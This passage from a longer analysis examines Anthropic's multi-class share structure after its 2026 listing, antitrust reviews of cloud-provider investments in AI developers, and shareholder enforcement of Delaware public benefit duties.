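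Infobae put Amazon's stake at 23.8 percent if all its convertible notes converted. The notes seem likely to convert into Class N stock, which would give Amazon a larger claim on Anthropic's value but no vote.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Two classes carry a claim on the company's value, and the other three exist only to allocate votes.

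**Anthropic's share classes**

| Class | Main holders | Vote on general matters | Claim on value | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes | The only class sold to the public |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
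| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No | A single share whose percentage never falls |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | No | Votes only on a narrow set of issues |

The Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their ownership stake would. They own about 10 percent of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

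### An ordinary shareholder vote

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish more detail about its computing contracts, and holders of 60 percent of the Class A shares support the proposal. The outcome depends on how Founder LLC votes. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote inside the LLC and that a majority of them directs the Class F share. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide the outcome.

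If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's draft filings. The seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no vote unless one abstains or leaves.

**A proposal backed by 60 percent of Class A votes**

| What Founder LLC does | Total vote in favour | Result |
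|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 80.0% | Passes |
| Votes against | 29.9% | Fails |
| Cannot agree | 60.0% | Passes |

The table applies if every Class A holder votes and a simple majority is enough. Public investors can win a vote only if the founders agree with them or are deadlocked. Buyers in the offering together received about 9 percent of Anthropic's issued shares and roughly 6 percent of the ordinary vote, assuming that Amazon, Google and the other partners who invested at the listing hold nearly all the Class N stock.

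Amazon and Google cannot vote on the proposal. If every Class N share became a Class A share, they would together have only about 14 percent of the total vote, and the founders would still outvote them. Their lack of votes therefore makes little difference to the outcome as long as the Class F share exists.

### An election of directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board seats, and the Class F and Class A holders elect the others. On a board of nine, for example, the trust might choose five directors. The founders could then decide the other four seats with their 50.1 percent if they voted together.

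Public investors therefore cannot elect a director if the founders oppose the candidate. Amazon would have to persuade either the trustees or at least four founders to support its candidate. The trustees have no financial interest, so they should be harder to persuade with a promise of more investment.

The trust's majority may be less secure than the example suggests. thezvi notes that one of the trust's seats works differently from the rest. If the trust has a majority of only one, that seat could decide a divided vote.

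Trustees also have no direct power over managers. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to appoint directors willing to remove him, replacing existing ones if necessary, and those directors would have to win a board vote.

Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic used one exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Amodei is also a founder and the sister of Dario Amodei. The trust can still elect its own directors, but a senior manager helps choose nominees who may later have to judge her work.

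### How a Class N share regains its vote

A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, subject to conditions in Anthropic's charter. Amazon therefore could not obtain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary. If it sold them to an unaffiliated buyer, the buyer would get the votes.

This makes Class N stock nearly as valuable as Class A stock to an investor that expects to sell. It also means that Amazon could give a buyer influence that Amazon itself doesn't have. A single buyer of its whole stake would own about 17 percent of the Class A shares but have only about 9 percent of the ordinary vote, because all the Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9 percent of that vote while the founders' share exists.

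Large stakes in Anthropic have changed hands unexpectedly before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2022. In 2024, its bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8 percent to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Amazon and Google could also try to buy Class A shares on the stock market, unless a contract forbids it. At the offer price, a tenth of the Class A stock would cost about $77 billion and carry about 5 percent of the vote. A company with that much to spend could probably gain more influence by offering Anthropic scarce computing capacity.

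### Rights that remain without an ordinary vote

International Business Times reports that Class N holders can vote where the law requires it. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires this mainly when a charter amendment would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of a particular class. Holders of that class then get a separate vote, even if their shares normally have none.

If Anthropic tried to stop Class N shares from converting when they are sold, for example, the Class N holders would probably have to approve the change. Amazon and Google own most of the Class N stock whose holders are publicly known, so together they could probably block it. They could not use this vote to stop a product launch or choose a chief executive, because neither requires changing the rights of Class N stock.

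Delaware's courts have interpreted this protection narrowly. In January 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled against holders of nonvoting stock in Fox and Snap who wanted a separate vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits. The court reasoned that the ability to sue officers belonged to shareholders generally and was not a special right of the nonvoting class. Amazon and Google could therefore lose something valuable without getting a vote on it if other shareholders lost it too.

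Contracts could also give the two companies power. Published accounts of the prospectus mention no board seat, observer or consent right for either company, but a note agreement or cloud contract could contain one. If Amazon's earlier preferred stock came with consent rights, they would ordinarily have ended when it became common stock, as in most of the venture contracts Kaplan and Strömberg studied.

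The listing also reduced the value of any special information rights, because Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports. Unlike other shareholders, Amazon and Google can still see how much of their computing capacity Anthropic uses and how many of their cloud customers are buying Claude, so they may notice a slowdown before it appears in those reports.

### How the trust's powers can change

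Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and described it as experimental. It disclosed then that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors.

That provision might have let outside investors bypass the trustees. Amazon and Google probably could not have used it, because they held nonvoting stock. But venture funds with voting shares could have joined with founders and employees to weaken the trust, for instance if they thought its directors were holding back profitable products.

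The Legal 500 found that Anthropic's first draft prospectus for its listing left control with the trust, and that a later amendment added the founders' special Class F share. The founders thus acquired a permanent majority of the ordinary vote shortly before public investors arrived.

According to thezvi, founders and employees can together overrule the trust. They would most likely do so through a joint vote of Class F and Class E stock, since Class E stock votes only on special matters. It is less clear how large a majority they would need, and whether the older supermajority provision remains in effect alongside this override.

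**Two ways of overriding the trustees**

| | Provision disclosed in 2023 | Structure at the 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can override | A supermajority of stockholders | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
| Could outside investors take part? | Yes, if they held voting stock | Apparently not |
| Could Amazon or Google take part? | Probably not | No |
| Main risk | Investors weaken the trust to increase profits | Managers and staff escape the trust's oversight |

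The new arrangement protects the trust much better against investors, but it gives a decisive role to the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. Suppose the trustees appointed directors to remove Dario Amodei after a dispute over a model's safety. He would have one of Founder LLC's seven votes, and the employees he manages would have the Class E votes.

According to thezvi, Class E voting power is almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged most of their stock has less to gain personally from overruling a cautious board. But they may still want a higher share price so that they can give more, and they may trust a chief executive they know over trustees they have rarely met.

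The override could also prevent a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, because staff who objected to a dismissal might be able to vote on it instead of threatening to leave. But a vote that took months would be little use if the board could install a new chief executive in a day.

### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' control has no expiry date. It ends only if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, which starts a 450-day transition. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The founders' special vote would end at least 540 days, or almost 18 months, after the departure that triggered the process.

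This would happen only if five of the seven founders left. If three remained, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote for as long as they stayed. The founders' share therefore becomes more concentrated as founders leave, until the transition is over.

The trust would be more powerful afterwards, because it would keep its right to elect most of the board, while founders and employees would presumably lose their joint override along with their special shares. thezvi concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic, but says it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, has a background in global health. A trust without enough technical knowledge could fail to recognise that a project was dangerous, even if it had the votes to stop it.

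Class A holders would gain too, since the founders could no longer outvote them in elections for the remaining directors. But The Standard reports that the board would be divided into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so only about a third would face election in any year. An activist investor might need several years to replace the directors the trust does not choose, and those directors would still be a minority of the board.

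Amazon and Google would still hold nonvoting stock, but if Amazon sold its whole stake after the founders' share was gone, the buyer would have about 17 percent of the ordinary vote, roughly twice as much as before. Anthropic also planned for the loss of the trust's share. If that share passed to someone who did not support the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

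### How little control investors accepted in the listing

Anthropic had no trouble selling shares on these terms. It set the price above its planned range and increased the number of shares on offer by about 19 percent. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to the founders, who sold a small part of their holdings.

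Seven business partners bought another $26.0 billion of Class N stock at the same time. They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an investment arm of the chip maker TSMC. The two sales together raised $119.5 billion.

The partners paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting shares. This suggests they placed little value on voting, although there are other reasons for the equal price. They could later sell their stock as Class A shares, and most of them also earn money supplying Anthropic with chips or cloud services.

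Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, about 17 percent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that closing price, the new shares Anthropic sold were worth $15.6 billion more than it had charged for them. Given this demand, it could probably have raised more money without offering investors more control.

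Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value before the listing, but governance does not seem to have been the cause. Reuters reported on 28 September that the founders planned to hold 50.1 percent of the vote. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers still valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their valuations to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

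The listing shows that a company whose shares are in strong demand can raise a record sum while giving investors almost no control. OpenAI, which was struggling to fill a much smaller round that autumn, may have had less freedom to refuse an investor's demands. The listing does not show what investors would have paid for Anthropic with an ordinary board. Some may have disliked the structure but bought anyway, because Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models to list and they had few comparable companies to choose from.

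### Whether this protects the mission

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors saw the danger of an unusual structure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. TIME was more concerned that Amazon and Google might pressure Anthropic as it came to need more of their money.

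The share classes are a strong defence against that pressure. Neither company can elect a director, vote for a hostile bid or join a shareholder campaign to change the board. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Anthropic's directors can delay a profitable model without worrying that investors will vote them out.

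The founders also have less to gain from reckless growth than their shareholdings suggest. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. No single founder controls the Class F share, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Protection from investors helps the mission only if the people it protects make good decisions. The founders run the company, believe in its strategy and have worked together for years, so they may make the same mistakes. Even after honouring their pledges, they would keep an average of about $4 billion each at the offer price. thezvi argues that the prospectus understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If the prospectus instead reflects the founders' priorities accurately, commercial pressure comes from them as well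 as from outside investors.

Founder control also blocks shareholders who want a company to be more careful. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted activists who raised child safety at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares let him outvote other investors. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Anthropic's shareholders could face the same obstacle if they wanted stricter testing and the founders disagreed.

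Anthropic differs from an ordinary founder-controlled company such as Meta because an independent trust elects most of its board. The trust could restrain the founders if a dispute divided them or turned their employees against them. If founders and employees were united, the trustees could probably delay them but, on thezvi's reading, could not stop them. Anthropic's structure is therefore much better evidence that Amazon and Google lack control than that outsiders can hold the founders to the mission.

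## Checking whether antitrust review limits an investor's influence

Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock in Anthropic, and Microsoft has no vote in choosing OpenAI's directors. One possible reason is antitrust law, which lets governments block or undo investments that harm competition. An investor that fears a review may ask for less control than its money could buy. This explanation is plausible only if reviewers look for votes and board seats.

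### The tests a reviewer applies

A merger reviewer first asks whether the investor has gained enough control for the deal to count as a merger. In the UK, the lowest level that counts is material influence, the ability to materially affect a company's strategic direction and commercial conduct. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine that conduct, and the highest is a controlling interest, which is outright legal control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger reviewer, can examine a deal when an investor reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one.

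An investor can have material influence with far less than half of the shares. UK companies need 75 percent of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, such as one changing their constitution. If holders of 80 percent of the shares vote, an investor with 21 percent can block the resolution alone. The CMA also considers board seats, supply contracts, the investor's expertise and any loans it could threaten to withdraw.

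The deal must also be big enough. In 2024 the CMA could review a deal only if the target company had UK sales above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. Once a deal is complete and public, the CMA has four months to act.

A separate American rule, section 8 of the Clayton Act, generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. FTC staff noted in 2025 that one director had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. That director was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Whether the overlap broke the rule would depend partly on how much the two companies competed at the time. The usual remedy is for the director to leave one board, so the investor loses a source of information but keeps its shares and contracts.

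An arrangement can also be illegal without giving anyone control. American merger law forbids buying even a minority stake if that may substantially lessen competition. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23 percent stake in General Motors. The stake had helped du Pont sell paint and fabric to the carmaker. Authorities can also challenge an exclusive supply contract between companies that own no shares in each other. In both cases they have to prove harm to competition, which usually takes much more evidence than counting an investor's votes.

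### What the American study found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic. In January 2024 it sent all five companies orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information without accusing them of breaking the law. It asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them and their practical effects, including on product releases and governance. The staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

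At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the AI company, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that providers differed in how much they used these rights, and that some of the companies had considered having the provider buy its AI partner outright.

Under the terms of at least one partnership, the AI company could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud, and it could not keep substantially better models for its own customers. If the investor is slow to prepare its cloud for a new model, it could delay the launch everywhere, although such terms do not let it forbid the release.

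The providers also learned far more than an ordinary shareholder would. One saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers. Another company said that placing employees inside its partner was the main way to transfer technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. These arrangements help a provider plan its data centres, and also compete with the company it funds.

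The staff doubted that investments and cloud purchases were separate decisions. One provider had said publicly that different teams negotiated the two, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. A provider also reasoned that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money. A supplier with other uses for its chips loses less by withholding them, which gives it more leverage.

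Much of the public version is blacked out, and the staff often write "at least one partnership" instead of naming the investor that holds a right. They did not assess whether any deal was illegal or measure its effect on competition. They found that the AI companies' discounts on computing were larger than some advertised ones, but could not compare them with discounts that other large customers negotiate privately.

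All five commissioners voted to release the report, according to the FTC, but two objected to part of it. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) rejected the section on "areas to watch", which suggested that the partnerships might restrict rivals' access to chips and engineers, make it costly for AI companies to change providers and expose sensitive information. Ferguson thought the study was too quick and narrow to support such predictions. He still wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from protecting themselves against competition by controlling AI innovators.

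Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection but wrote that the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products. She suggested studying whether contracts between these companies impose design requirements that restrict speech. Such a requirement would give an investor much more say over how a model is used than a rule about where it launches first.

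Ferguson was right that three partnerships are too few to establish what will happen to a whole industry. But his objection does not weaken the findings about what the contracts contained, because those came from the companies' own documents.

Law firms disagreed about what the report would lead to. In *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), Squire Patton Boggs took the two statements as a sign that the incoming Republican majority would scrutinise AI deals more closely. By August, Troutman (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the new administration was emphasising AI innovation. Amazon and Google went on to invest billions more in Anthropic.

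### What the British reviews decided

The CMA examined the same three partnerships and took no action against any of them, for three different reasons.

**UK decisions on the three partnerships**

| Partnership | Decision | Influence found | Why the review ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Sales and market share too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Did not count as a merger |
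| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence, but not de facto control | No increase in the level of control |

In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and it was Anthropic's main cloud provider. The CMA accepted that such rights, or dependence on a supplier's computing, could contribute to material influence. But the partnership met neither threshold for merger review, because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter.

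Amazon also had a right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, with time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The right did not let Amazon block a sale, but it could discourage other bidders, who might spend months preparing an offer only for Amazon to beat it. Published accounts of Anthropic's 2026 prospectus do not mention the right, so it may have ended by the time of the listing.

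Anthropic's UK sales are probably now large enough to meet the sales test for antitrust review. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and made an operating loss of $693 million, so its revenue must have been at least $8.3 billion if it counted all that computing as an expense. Over a full year at that rate, UK customers would need to provide less than 1 percent of its revenue to exceed the £100 million threshold that has applied since 2025. A similar investment today would therefore be much less likely to avoid review on the grounds that Anthropic's sales were too small.

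The outcome of Google's case did depend on its influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) relied partly on Google having no votes and no right to a board seat. Google could consult Anthropic's managers on significant issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Internal documents showed frequent contact with Google, most of it technical, and no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's commercial interests.

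This reasoning treats Amazon as a check on Google. It holds when the two companies disagree, for example over whose chips Anthropic should use, but is weaker when they want the same thing, such as larger computing purchases or prompt access to new models for their cloud customers. The decision also predates Anthropic's commitment to buy at least $114.5 billion of computing from Google, so it is weak evidence of Google's influence in 2026.

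### Influence without a remedy

The Microsoft case shows that an investor can have a great deal of influence without any consequence under merger law. The CMA began its inquiry in December 2023, just after Altman's return to OpenAI, because it suspected that Microsoft's control had increased. During the inquiry, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

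By then the CMA was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained over OpenAI in 2019. It had not investigated that year because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. It looked again in February 2023, after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and decided that Microsoft's level of influence had probably not changed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

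The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examined three possible sources of control, including governance. It found that Microsoft's formal governance rights were mostly ordinary investor protections. The earlier agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right. The CMA judged that Microsoft had been influential in Altman's return but had not driven it, since OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board.

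The CMA found stronger evidence of influence in computing. Microsoft's control of supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In January 2025, more than a year into the inquiry, Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. It kept only a right of first refusal on most new capacity and let OpenAI build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. The CMA relied heavily on these changes in deciding that Microsoft did not have control.

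Microsoft's licence and commercial rights were the third source. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's models. The published decision does not show whether Microsoft objected. However, OpenAI made a deal with Apple and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said targeted Microsoft's customers. OpenAI also chose which models to develop and what research to pursue.

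OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it, then in September 2024 described Microsoft's power over five "critical inputs", whose names the CMA redacted. OpenAI also complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights (probably its veto) to gain more influence during OpenAI's restructuring. By then OpenAI was seeking more freedom from Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. Both companies had earlier had a reason to play that dependence down.

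*Open and shut*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the inquiry took 15 months even though it mainly concerned whether the CMA had the power to act. According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove told the BBC that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The CMA's published reasoning can explain the outcome on its own, but it doesn't rule out political pressure. The CMA acknowledged that there is no bright line between material influence and de facto control, so officials had room to decide either way.

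Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, said that it concerned only jurisdiction, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, so it did not clear the partnership of harming competition. Even if the CMA had found a recent increase in control, it could have imposed a remedy only after showing that the change was likely to lessen competition substantially. Microsoft's 2024 arrangement with the AI company Inflection, in which it hired Inflection's chief executive and many of its staff, met the test for control. The CMA treated the arrangement as a merger but cleared it because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition, according to Data Phoenix's *The CMA's investigation into the Google-Anthropic partnership is officially in Phase 1*.

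The UK has since started requiring Google and Apple to report certain deals to the CMA and wait before completing them, as Cleary Gottlieb's *UK competition update* explains. The duty starts when either company reaches a 15 percent holding, slightly above Google's 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic after the listing. It does not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

### The European reviews and the Google search case

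In January 2024 the European Commission began checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under European merger law. That law applies only if an investor gains lasting power to exercise decisive influence over the company, which is a higher threshold than the UK's. The Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained that power. It continued to ask about exclusivity terms, which it can challenge under separate rules on agreements between companies.

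Germany's test is closer to the UK's and covers any competitively significant influence. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided in November 2023 that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was not subject to German merger control. Microsoft had probably gained enough influence in 2019, but the authority had no power to review the investment then because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany.

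An American case threatened Google's stake in Anthropic, although the case was not about whether Google controlled the company. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department then proposed that Google sell its AI investments so that it could not use them to extend its dominance to products that might replace search.

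Anthropic opposed the sale because it feared that forcing a large shareholder to sell would lower the value of its shares and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Google kept its stake and bought more Anthropic stock at the November 2026 listing.

The abandoned demand shows that nonvoting stock does not fully protect an investor from antitrust law. A court can order a company to sell shares, voting or not, as a remedy for illegal conduct elsewhere. The demand also shows that an AI company can side with its investor in such a case, because a forced sale would hurt both.

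### Whether review keeps investors weak

There is some evidence that fear of review has limited what investors ask for. The CMA counted it in Google's favour that the company had no votes or board seats, so forgoing them has a clear legal benefit. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while regulators were examining the partnership. It also reduced its control over OpenAI's computing before the CMA decided the case.

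Each of these has another explanation. Microsoft thought the observer seat was no longer necessary, and OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying. Google's agreement with Anthropic on consultation rights dates from October 2022, long before any authority examined their partnership. The terms therefore can't have been a response to an inquiry, but antitrust could still have been a motive, because investors can anticipate a review.

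The founders of both companies also wanted to keep control from outside investors, which gave them their own reason to withhold votes. If antitrust were the main reason investors lack votes, those with little to fear from a review should have obtained more control. But SoftBank, which does not run a rival cloud or a leading AI model, has no vote in choosing OpenAI's directors either.

Anthropic's share structure is better evidence for the antitrust explanation. Some venture funds held voting shares while Amazon and Google accepted nonvoting ones, as one would expect if votes carried more antitrust risk for large technology companies. But Anthropic may also have been more willing to give votes to a venture fund than to a supplier that competes with it.

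Antitrust law has therefore probably helped shape the kind of stake cloud providers hold, especially at Anthropic. It has had much less effect on the size of those stakes. None of these authorities made Microsoft, Amazon or Google sell its investment, and Amazon and Google together owned more than a quarter of Anthropic's issued shares after the listing.

### How influence escapes tests built on votes

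American law requires companies to notify the authorities before many large acquisitions, but this mainly applies to voting shares. An investor can generally buy nonvoting stock, or notes that have not yet converted into voting shares, without giving notice. The authorities can still investigate these deals, but they may have to learn about them from the press. Britain's CMA did not discover Google's consultation rights until April 2024, 18 months after the first agreement, and only because it was investigating Amazon.

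Supply contracts are even harder to review as mergers. A share purchase changes ownership on a specific date, but an AI company can become dependent on a cloud provider over several years as it adapts its software to the provider's chips and signs larger contracts. Each amendment on its own may not look like a change of control, and the time limit for reviewing the original deal may expire before the dependence becomes serious.

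Forcing an investor to sell its shares would not end that dependence either. If Google had sold its stake in Anthropic, it might have become a tougher supplier, because harming Anthropic's business would no longer have cost it money as a shareholder. Reducing the dependence would require changing the contracts, for example by removing exclusivity or making it easier to switch providers.

Antitrust law also protects competition, not an AI company's safety decisions. Suppose a cloud provider pressed a company to release a model before testing was finished. Customers would get another product sooner, and competition might increase. An antitrust authority would have little reason to object, even if the provider had used its control of the company's computing to force the release.

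## Enforcing public benefit duties as a shareholder

A shareholder could object to a rushed release even where an antitrust authority would have no reason to. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must weigh the public's interests as well as profit. The shareholder would probably still lose, because Delaware law lets few people sue over this duty and protects careful directors, whether they are accused of neglecting safety or of spending too much on it.

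### The duty and who can enforce it

Section 362 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a PBC to be "intended to produce a public benefit". Section 365, as printed in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set weights for these interests, so a board may favour profit in some decisions and the mission in others.

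Members of the public cannot enforce this duty. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. If criminals used Claude to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue Anthropic's directors for balancing interests poorly, though it might have a claim under other laws. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

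Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own enough stock, alone or together, on the day they file. In an unlisted PBC, they need at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. In a listed PBC, they need at least 2 percent or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only suits brought on the company's behalf, so a smaller shareholder might have been able to sue in their own name. Delaware extended the threshold in 2020 to cover "any other type of action".

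Section 367 counts outstanding shares, whether or not they carry votes. Amazon and Google could therefore sue Anthropic's directors over the balancing duty, even though neither company can elect directors. Convertible notes would not count until converted into shares.

### How a listing widens the group

The $2 million alternative is lower than the 2 percent threshold for any listed company worth more than $100 million. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic announced in May 2026, a 2 percent holding was worth about $19 billion.

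**What plaintiffs must own to sue over the balancing duty**

| Company | Threshold that applies | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before its listing, at $965bn | 2% of shares | $19bn |
| Anthropic after its listing | $2m of shares | $2m |
| OpenAI while unlisted, at $1.25tn | 2% of shares | $25bn |
| OpenAI if it lists | $2m of shares | $2m |

The number of shares plaintiffs need depends on the price on the day they file. At Anthropic's initial price range of $70 to $78, they would have needed between 28,572 and 25,642 shares. At the final offer price of $83, they needed 24,097, so a thousand small investors could have qualified together with 25 shares each. At the first day's close of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), they needed about 20,600.

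OpenAI's smaller shareholders have no such route. The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank are known to own more than 2 percent, and Amazon and Nvidia probably do too. Most of these holders do business with OpenAI and would have reason to settle a disagreement privately. Employees could pool their shares, but they would need $25 billion worth and would have to be willing to sue their employer's directors.

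A funding condition that pushes a company to list therefore also gives thousands of other people the right to challenge the board, which the investor may not want. Some of them think the company should do more testing, even if it earns less. An advocacy group could gain that right by buying $2 million of shares, then sell them after the case.

### The only court decision so far

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but there was no direct case law on it until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. No published decision appears to have applied section 367 yet. The plaintiffs in the 2026 case held nearly 30 percent of the company's common stock, so nobody disputed that they met the ownership threshold.

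The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students. It had promised its lenders that it would keep at least $17 million in cash, and in January 2025 it was about to break that promise. Two funds already held 25.5 percent of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt. One day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in return for the right to turn that debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' holding to nearly 85 percent. They also obtained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new stock, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers.

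MPower had almost no time to replace the money, and its PBC status did not strengthen its position. Owners of more than half the stock asked for a shareholder vote, but the company never held one. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the deal.

The shareholders sued the committee for breach of duty and the funds for helping it. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed both claims without a trial. He relied on section 365(b), under which PBC directors satisfy their duties if a decision is "informed and disinterested" and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs must allege facts showing that the directors failed this test.

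The MPower plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested. Plaintiffs at Anthropic would probably dispute that its directors were disinterested, since the founders on its board own stock worth billions. But under section 365(c), owning stock in the PBC does not by itself create a conflict unless it would in an ordinary corporation.

Cook left open how well informed the directors must be. Plaintiffs may have to show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness, or only that the directors' efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable. The MPower plaintiffs failed under either standard. Cook held that a PBC plaintiff must allege failures on all three interests that directors must balance, and these plaintiffs complained only that the committee's adviser had not searched hard enough for a better price.

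He treated the "sound judgment" part of the test as a question of waste, which requires that the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower had received money it badly needed.

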